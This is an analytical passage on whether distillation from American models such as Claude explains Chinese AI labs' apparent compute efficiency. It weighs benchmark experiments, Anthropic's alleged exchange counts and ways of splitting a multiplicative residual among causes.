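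These savings include the roughly tenfold gain that Epoch AI attributes to reasoning training itself, because training on R1's answers gave the student models a method they didn't have. A follower that already trains reasoning models would gain less from the same kind of data.

The gains were also narrower than the table suggests. Alibaba's report includes scores on other tests for the 32-billion-parameter student and for QwQ-32B, a model of the same size that Alibaba trained with large-scale reinforcement learning.

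| Test | DeepSeek-R1 | R1 distilled into Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 79.8 | 72.6 | 79.5 |
| AIME 2025 | 70.0 | 49.6 | 69.5 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 64.3 | 54.5 | 62.7 |
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 71.6 | 45.6 | 72.0 |
| Arena-Hard (open-ended requests) | 92.3 | 60.8 | 89.5 |

The student is 7 points behind R1 on AIME 2024, but 20 points behind on AIME 2025 and more than 30 behind on open-ended requests. QwQ-32B is close to R1 on all five tests. Alibaba had an interest in making QwQ-32B look good, and DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to the student, which would probably have improved it. Even so, an analyst who looked only at AIME 2024 and MATH would greatly overestimate how much of R1's capability the student had absorbed.

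Epoch AI looks at Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to find savings across a wider range of skills. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on one-sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training method, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving here.

Epoch AI also considers the small versions of OpenAI's models, which OpenAI distilled from the full ones. Judging by their speed, the small versions plausibly have several times fewer parameters. In direct comparisons, people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time. But the mini models often do worse on questions that require a lot of factual knowledge, and having fewer parameters doesn't necessarily mean a model took less compute to train.

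From this evidence, Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can narrow a compute gap several-fold but probably can't close a tenfold one. A saving of that size would explain the central residual of 1.5 calculated earlier, and a fourfold saving would also explain the residual of 3.6 for a follower whose methods are six months behind. The estimate is a judgement based on a few cases measured in different ways.

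### Experiments from 2026

Two experiments with small models show how much the result of distillation depends on the student model and the data. *The Distillation Game* (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B, a Meta model with about 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from three commercial models. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems, and MATH is a harder set.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH |
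|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Questions and final answers | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Worked solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Worked solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

The Llama model's starting score on GSM8K is suspiciously low. In Alibaba's tests, other models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored between 44 and 88 percent before any post-training. The Llama model was probably failing to give its answers in the required form, and learning to do so may account for much of its very large gain. On MATH, worked solutions added only 1 to 5 points beyond what the student gained from questions and final answers.

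*DistillGuard* (2026) started with a more capable student, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that had already been through post-training. After training on answers from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, its score on a MATH test went from 68.4 to 67.8 percent, and its coding score fell by 3 points. Training on R1's answers had brought another Qwen2.5 model of the same size to 92.8 percent on MATH. The *DistillGuard* experiment took only about 15 hours on a single GPU, so it may have used too little data to show what a serious effort could achieve.

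The same experiment suggests that the teacher's reasoning is the valuable part. When the student trained on answers with the reasoning removed, its MATH score fell to 31.4 percent, less than half its score before training. Closed models generally hide their full reasoning, but Anthropic says DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished response, and that Moonshot AI tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. Summaries of the reasoning may also help a student, as they did in *The Distillation Game*, though they taught it less than full reasoning did.

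Neither experiment shows what happens when a lab trains a model like Kimi K3 on billions of tokens from Claude. Testing that would require training two large models that differ only in whether they had a teacher, and no lab has published such a comparison.

### The alleged volumes

Anthropic has accused several Chinese labs of distilling Claude and has published the number of exchanges it attributes to each. In February 2026, it announced that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, June 2026) describes a letter in which Anthropic attributed 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5 to Alibaba.

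In September, Anthropic published a much larger count for Alibaba. The count covers more than 151 million exchanges beginning in May, according to a news report carried by WDEZ, a US radio station. This period may overlap with the earlier count's, so the two counts can't simply be added.

Exchanges vary in length, so Interconnects assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens for each. The table uses the lower figure and compares the resulting total with the 4 billion tokens that DeepSeek used to distil R1.

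| Lab | Exchanges | Tokens at 10,000 each | Compared with R1's 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 0.4 times |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 34 billion | 8.5 times |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 130 billion | 33 times |
| Alibaba (June count) | 28.8 million | 288 billion | 72 times |
| Alibaba (September count) | 151 million | 1.5 trillion | 380 times |

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only 3.75 billion tokens even at 25,000 tokens each, too few to matter much as training text. Interconnects predicted a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model and suggested that a small team might have been running an experiment.

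The other labs' volumes are large enough to make a difference. Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects and worked on Olmo 3, says the model's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens and that a set ten times as large would be reasonable. MiniMax's estimated 130 billion tokens would fit within those 200 billion. Alibaba's 1.5 trillion would equal about 4 percent of the text it used to pre-train Qwen3.

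The assumed length may be too high for coding and tool use, which Anthropic says are mainly what Moonshot AI and MiniMax wanted from Claude. One such task can take dozens of exchanges, and each may resend the earlier text. If each exchange contained only 1,000 new tokens, Moonshot AI would have collected 3.4 billion and MiniMax 13 billion. Moonshot AI's total would be slightly smaller than R1's training set.

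Token counts also don't measure the value of the prompts. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives to open models*, Lambert says that typical fine-tuning sets have around a million prompts and that good prompts are often the hardest part to get. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would supply about 15% of a set that size if each one produced a useful new prompt.

### What the counts leave open

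The counts come from Anthropic, and nobody has verified them independently. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the US think tank SCSP, describes the first four as lower bounds that cover different periods. China's commerce ministry says US officials' allegations of industrial-scale distillation have no basis in fact or law, according to Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026; roughly, "Anthropic says Chinese models leaked Chinese users' data to its model for distillation").

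Some of the exchanges may have had little to do with training. Labs reach Claude through resellers, and Anthropic says one network of resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It also accuses DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot AI of misusing their own users' data, some of which ended up in requests to Claude. Begeek's *La Chine au cœur de cinq campagnes visant à distiller Claude* (2026) (roughly, "China at the heart of five campaigns to distil Claude") says that a campaign linked to Moonshot AI used Claude to analyse images from surveillance cameras. Labelling images can produce training data or simply be an ordinary use of the model.

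Anthropic can count the answers it sent, but it can't see how many of them a lab trained on. Labs usually discard many answers. For one Qwen3 training set, Alibaba removed answers that were wrong, repetitive or apparently guessed, then used only a selection of the rest. Training on a teacher's output sometimes makes the student worse, which Interconnects says has surprised researchers many times.

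The evidence that a lab wanted the data for training is strongest for MiniMax. Anthropic says it watched the campaign while MiniMax was still training its model, and that the timing matched MiniMax's public plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. This suggests that MiniMax wanted the newest model's answers, but it doesn't show how much those answers improved MiniMax's own model.

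The counts also cover only one teacher, Claude. AsiaOne reports that Alibaba researchers used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to create training material for smaller Qwen models in languages other than Chinese. Researchers at Meituan and Shanghai Jiao Tong University used GPT-4o's plans to teach a smaller model to coordinate AI agents. A lab can also run open-weight teachers on its own chips without anyone counting the exchanges. Distillation may therefore have helped DeepSeek more than its small Claude count suggests, and helped Alibaba much less than its large count suggests.

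### What the follower still has to do

A teacher model's answers work best at the start of post-training. Lambert says they help most when a model enters a new field, such as research-level physics, where American labs are far ahead. A lab collects problems, gets solutions from a frontier model and fine-tunes its own model on them. Making that model as good as GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 then takes much more work, including further data generation and filtering and a lot of reinforcement learning.

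For example, Alibaba first fine-tuned its largest Qwen3 model on solutions from QwQ-32B, an earlier Alibaba model, and kept this stage small to leave room for later improvement. Reinforcement learning on just 3,995 problems then raised the model's AIME 2024 score from 70.1 to 85.1 percent.

The follower has to do this later training on its own chips. Most of the compute in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts, and Interconnects notes that another model's attempts can't replace those of the model being trained. Z.AI trained GLM-5 with separate stages of reinforcement learning for reasoning, agentic tasks and general skills. Moonshot AI used reinforcement learning on text and images together for Kimi K2.5.

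Labs also increasingly use their own models as teachers. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a shift in 2026 toward training many specialist models and merging them into one through on-policy distillation. The lab owns the specialists, so it has access to their full output probabilities and doesn't need a rival's model at this stage.

Access to the strongest model may matter less than it seems. Lambert says people building the leading open fine-tuning datasets have struggled to use the strongest models well as teachers, and that a smaller model often works better as a teacher. This is consistent with the capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues measured. Lambert also thinks Claude Fable 5 came out too late to have much effect on GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3.

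Lambert concludes that distillation is becoming less important as labs do more reinforcement learning. The alleged volume of distillation gives some reason to doubt this. If Anthropic's figures are right, the largest campaign it knew of grew from 13 million exchanges in February to 151 million in September. Labs probably wouldn't spend so much money and effort evading Anthropic's restrictions if they got little out of it. They may be using Claude more to create tasks, grade answers and clean data than to produce answers to copy, which would help their models in ways that experiments with fixed answers don't measure.

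## Whether the residual can be assigned to distillation or to efficiency

Distillation alone could account for a residual of 1.5, and so could copied ideas combined with a modest invention by the follower. The size of the residual doesn't show which is the cause. People have still made confident claims about it, mostly on other grounds.

### What people have claimed

In February 2026, Anthropic said that Chinese labs' advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". It had traced requests to particular labs through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, information from other companies. The tracing is good evidence of who was using Claude, but it doesn't measure how much the labs' own models improved, so "in significant part" is Anthropic's judgement.

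The same month, OpenAI told a House committee that it had seen signs of continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models, according to Defense One (2026). In April, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, accused foreign entities of distilling American models on an industrial scale. In his memo, quoted by PBS, he described them as "principally based in China". According to Defense One, he also wrote that the copies don't match the original models but look comparable on select benchmarks. If so, part of the residual comes from benchmark scores that overstate the copies' capability.

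Just Security concluded that China's apparent efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", citing the disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic. That is probably true, but it is consistent with distillation supplying anywhere from a tenth of the gains to nearly all of them.

Others think distillation matters much less. Interconnects wouldn't call it "a crucial factor" in what Chinese labs achieve in post-training. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be*, argues that a teacher's answers mostly get a model started on reasoning problems, and that the large gains come later, from reinforcement learning on the model's own attempts. DeepSeek showed early on that a lab can skip the first step and train a reasoning model from a plain pre-trained one with reinforcement learning alone, though the result was less efficient and a little odd. Beren works at Zyphra, an AI company that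 also distils from other models, so he knows the practice well but has some reason to play it down.

OpenAI had complained about distillation, but two people there were cautious about attributing Kimi K3's performance to it. In a post quoted in Zvi's *On Kimi K3*, Dean Ball wrote that distillation couldn't explain away the model's performance. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is 'Pretty Good,' Won't Confirm Distillation* that Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot AI had distilled OpenAI's models. His answer leaves open whether Moonshot AI distilled Claude.

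Epoch AI considered three ways labs with little compute could keep up: inventing better methods, copying ideas, and distillation. It finds distillation the most convincing but expects it to close only part of the gap. scaling01 is sure only that distillation contributed something. SCSP's October 2026 report grants that "convergence does not establish causation" and that benchmark data alone can't separate the effects of Chinese engineering from those of distillation. This concession carries some weight because the report warns about distillation.

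The question was still open in September, when Lambert and Denain of Epoch AI spent about 13 minutes of a podcast discussing whether distillation explains the gap (Lambert, 2026, *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*). Lambert introduced the episode by saying that both were very uncertain about where AI is heading.

### How the Chinese side has answered

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3 Tech Blog* describes K3 as a very large model built on two of the company's own architectural changes. A lab could describe its model this way whether or not it had also used distillation.

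*AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that researchers objected to the lack of evidence for the American claims, and that some pointed to K3's technical innovations. A Fudan University commentary treats the distillation charge as a new round of technology controls, driven by unease about China's open-source models. The commentary may be right about the motive even if the labs did distil.

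### Gavin Leech's percentages

The most specific public estimates come from Gavin Leech, an independent AI researcher. In late 2025, he listed reasons why Chinese models might look closer to American ones on benchmarks than they really were. He didn't consider distillation a major factor and gave it "maybe another 5%".

After K3's release, Leech published a guess at what lay behind its unusually large benchmark gains, which Zvi reproduces:

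| Suggested cause | Share of the gains |
|---|---|
| Tuning to benchmarks | 25% |
| Tuning to common uses, with shallow generalization | 20% |
| Cheating on tests and exploiting flaws in scoring | 20% |
| Distillation from Claude | 15% |
| Innovations that frontier labs don't already have | 10% |
| Better general ability on unfamiliar tasks | 10% |

The two estimates don't show that distillation tripled in importance, because the first was a share of the apparent parity of Chinese models in general, and the second was a share of one model's gains.

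Neither estimate is a share of a compute residual. About two-thirds of the second estimate is attributed to causes that raise scores more than they raise general ability. If we nevertheless applied Leech's 15 percent to the logarithm of a sixfold residual, distillation would have multiplied effective compute by only 1.3.

Leech assigns 3 of the 15 percentage points to imitating Claude's answers and the other 12 to having frontier models grade K3's synthetic data or choose among its answers, so most of the 15 percent isn't copying in the ordinary sense. Lambert doubts that labs use the strongest models as teachers during reinforcement learning, because it would cost too much and grading is messy. But labs can use a model as a judge to select data before reinforcement learning, so Leech and Lambert could both be right.

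Leech set aside one of K3's engineering innovations because it saved GPU time without directly improving capability. Zvi replied that such savings let a lab train a larger model. The larger model is more capable, but it also uses more training compute, so the saving doesn't add to the residual.

mtslive, in *America First*, cites Leech's breakdown as a rough guess and suggests that someone should measure how much of each foreign release depends on American models. Leech's figures are useful mainly for showing how many causes a serious estimate has to include.

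### Signs of Claude in the models

Some evidence for distillation doesn't depend on compute. Zvi quotes a user who found that K3 called itself Claude about one time in ten. Leech cites a comparison of writing habits that placed an earlier Kimi model closer to Claude than to its own base model. Lambert explains that a model trained to predict another model's text picks up phrases that recur in it. He thinks a model would probably not call itself Claude unless its developer had obtained Claude's reasoning text.

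These signs make it likely that Claude's text was in the training data, but they don't show how much it helped, because a model could learn a name or a style without becoming better at mathematics.

A more informative test would measure skills that the teacher model refuses to demonstrate. Some users found K3 surprisingly weak at cybersecurity, and one suggested that Claude's refusals make cyber skills hard to distil. But the weakness could also come from poor reasoning on long tasks or from a lab leaving cyber tasks out of its training data. GLM-5.2 doesn't fit the refusal theory well, since it lagged less on UK AISI's short cyber tasks than on CAISI's broader test suite.

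A follower can outperform the model it was distilled from. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was at one point ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and Interconnects credits much of this to good distillation from Opus. K3's lead over American models in web page design therefore doesn't rule out that Moonshot AI distilled from them.

Timing hasn't settled the matter either. scaling01 looked for a sudden acceleration that might mark the start of large-scale distillation, and found that Chinese labs had progressed faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. scaling01 also offers other explanations, including that catching up is easier than leading and that the index covers skills that reinforcement learning readily improves. SCSP's chart of the ECI shows Chinese labs catching up earlier, with the gap shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3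 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November.

### Why elimination fails

Many arguments about follower models work by elimination. One version is that a lab's compute and engineering can't account for its results, so distillation must. The same reasoning can also be used against distillation. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) asks whether the talk of distillation is a distraction, and points to the Chinese labs' own fundamental capability.

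Both versions need a reliable limit on every other cause, since distillation and better data selection can produce the same residual.

People sometimes disagree about whether there is anything to explain. Zvi thinks K3's size, 2.8 trillion parameters, accounts for many of its gains. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *On Kimi K3* disagrees because K3 uses few of those parameters for each token. The commenter guessed that K3 uses 65 billion per token and Claude Opus 4.8 uses 650 billion. K3's configuration later showed that it uses 104 billion, which is still far below the guess for Opus. K3 leaves little capability unexplained if Zvi is right, but it may leave a lot if the commenter is right.

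Elimination also fails if the efficiency estimate already includes distillation. Moonshot AI credits part of K3's 2.5-fold efficiency gain over K2 to better data. If Claude wrote or selected some of that data, the gain includes help from a teacher model.

Suppose an analyst starts with a sixfold residual, finds that the follower's data and methods make it four times as efficient, and assigns the remaining factor of 1.5 to distillation. If teacher-written data accounts for half of the fourfold gain on a logarithmic scale, which is a factor of 2, then distillation contributed a factor of 3 (1.5 × 2).

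### Dividing a sixfold residual

Even with perfect information about the causes, there would be no single natural way to divide the residual into percentages. In the toy example, the residual of 6 could come from better methods doubling the lab's effective compute and distillation tripling it. The lab would then have trained on 1 unit of compute and got the result expected from 6, a gain of 5 units.

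If we count efficiency first, it takes the lab from 1 unit to 2, and distillation takes it from 2 to 6, so we credit distillation with 4 of the 5 units gained. If we count distillation first, it takes the lab from 1 to 3, so we credit it with only 2 of the 5.

| How the gain is divided | Efficiency | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Extra units, efficiency first | 20% | 80% |
| Extra units, distillation first | 60% | 40% |
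| Logarithms | 39% | 61% |

Logarithms are the better choice here because capability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, and the split no longer depends on which factor is counted first. Distillation's share is ln 3 / ln 6, or 61 percent. With k at 5 points, distillation adds 5.5 of the residual's 9 points.

But 61 percent is a share of the unexplained part, and the model's compute may explain most of its capability. Without distillation, the lab would still have a twofold advantage over the scaling law's prediction.

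The more useful question for policy is how far the lab would fall back without distillation. At the central values for k and the frontier's progress, losing a factor of 3 from distillation would put the lab about four months further behind. Losing the twofold gain from better methods would set it back two and a half months.

### When the causes depend on each other

The example assumes that distillation triples effective compute whatever else the lab does. In practice, a weak student may be unable to use a strong teacher's answers, and a lab needs good training methods to build on them.

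Suppose instead that better methods alone double effective compute, distillation alone does nothing, and the two together multiply it by 6. Removing distillation lowers the multiplier from 6 to 2, so distillation seems responsible for a factor of 3. Removing the better methods lowers it from 6 to 1, so they seem responsible for the full factor of 6. On the logarithmic scale, distillation's share is 61 percent and the methods' share is 100 percent, which add up to 161 percent.

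An analyst can make the shares add up to 100 percent by averaging over the order in which the causes are added, as Mertens and colleagues did for the variation in test scores. That gives distillation 31 percent and methods 69 percent. These shares are a reasonable convention, but they don't predict what would happen if the lab lost access to its teacher model.

The opposite problem arises when one cause can replace another. Beren thinks Chinese labs could pay experts to write worked solutions, as American labs do, or have a model generate many answers and train on the best. They use foreign models because this is cheaper. If distillation triples a lab's effective compute and the best substitute multiplies it by 2.5, losing the teacher model reduces the lab's effective compute by only a factor of 1.2, or about three weeks of frontier progress. The loss would be larger while the lab was building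 the substitute.

tilmanr and Schaeffer ask a question of this kind when they consider what would happen to the gap if American labs slowed down. They single out distillation partly because they think it is comparatively easy to stop. A cause can deserve attention from policymakers for that reason even if its share of the residual is modest.

### What the residual can limit

A residual can still set an upper limit on distillation's net contribution, provided that the analyst can limit the other factors. If the factors multiply, then:

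distillation = residual / (compute error × score inflation × relative methods)

The compute error is the true training compute divided by the estimate. The relative methods factor is the follower's efficiency without distillation divided by the frontier's efficiency. The next table assumes a sixfold residual and uses a plausible but invented range for each factor. The lowest value for relative methods corresponds to the follower's methods being six months behind the frontier's.

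| Factor | Least left for distillation | Most left for distillation |
|---|---|---|
| Compute error | 1.5 | 1 |
| Score inflation | 2.2 | 1 |
| Relative methods | 1.5 | 0.42 |
| Distillation's multiplier | 1.2 | 14 |

Distillation could have contributed anywhere from almost nothing to more than the whole residual, and ordinary differences between models would widen that range further. The factors are unlikely to all be at the same extreme, so the likely range is narrower, but nobody knows the factors well enough to say by how much.

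The limit is more useful for the central residual of 1.5. If the compute and scores are right and the follower's methods are no more than six months behind, distillation contributed at most a factor of 3.6. A tenfold contribution would require the follower's own methods to be more than a year behind, which is hard to believe of labs that released reasoning models within months of o1. This is consistent with Epoch AI's doubt, based on different evidence, that distillation can close a tenfold gap.

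This limit depends on the central inputs. Other plausible inputs gave residuals from 0.35 to 13. With a residual of 13, distillation could account for a factor of up to about 31, so the limit would rule out very little.

A lower limit is harder to establish. To show that distillation must have helped, an analyst has to prove that the follower's methods weren't good enough to produce the residual, and outsiders can't easily observe a lab's methods.

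The absence of a residual also doesn't rule out distillation. If a lab's methods are a third as efficient as the frontier's and distillation triples its effective compute, the residual multiplier is exactly 1. The lab's model performs as expected for its compute, but it would have performed much worse without distillation.

K3 may be a partial example. Zvi cites an estimate by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that puts K3 about eight months behind, judging mainly by its pre-training. Zvi thinks its post-training is closer to the frontier, partly because of distillation. In early results, K3 also fell exactly on the Chinese trend for the ECI, but this is weak evidence about distillation. If earlier Chinese models were also distilled from American ones, the trend already includes the gains from distillation.

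### The November 2026 delays

Observing how a lab does after it loses access to distillation would be better evidence than dividing up a residual. Something like this seems to have happened in November 2026, when The Business Times carried a Reuters report of trouble at Z.AI and Moonshot AI.

Z.AI had hoped to finish GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, by the end of the year. A person familiar with the matter said the new US restrictions on computing power could delay it until early 2027 or later. Z.AI did not immediately respond to Reuters.

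Moonshot AI's case is different because its longer wait between releases is only a forecast, which assumes the company loses all its overseas computing power. The forecast is evidence about Moonshot's dependence on chips, not about distillation.

The report says efforts to prevent distillation "have slowed Chinese AI development". For Z.AI, this claim rests on the same anonymous person, who said better safeguards were partly to blame. GLM-5.5 also has about four times as many parameters as the company's existing flagship, and a training run of that size could be delayed for ordinary engineering reasons.

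Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls and the state of China's chip stacks alongside the distillation crackdown. These pressures overlapped, so their effects are hard to separate. The new US rule probably didn't cause most of Z.AI's initial delay, because it took effect only on November 19. But earlier chip controls were already in force, and data centers may have begun turning away Chinese customers before then.

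Both pressures can also lower the residual by delaying a model's release. If methods improve sixfold a year, releasing the same model three months later lowers its residual by a factor of about 1.6, whether the lab was waiting for better training data or running the same number of operations on fewer chips.

If Z.AI kept to its schedule, having fewer chips would affect the residual differently from losing a useful teacher model. With fewer chips, it would have to train on less compute, so expected and measured capability would both fall and the residual would stay about the same. Without a useful teacher, it could still train on as much compute, so expected capability would stay the same, but measured capability would fall and the residual would shrink.

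Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicted that an end to distillation would be a temporary setback for some labs, and worst for independent ones. Z.AI is independent, so its delay fits that prediction. But the delay would also fit if chips were the main problem, since large technology companies have more computing power to fall back on. A better test would compare labs that distilled heavily but trained on chips in China with labs that rented chips abroad but distilled little. If only the first group fell behind, the crackdown on distillation would be the more likely cause.

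On November 23, Z.AI launched GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion. If so, the lab's own methods produced a large gain while safeguards against distillation were tightening. However, the existing model may already have been trained on the outputs of American models.
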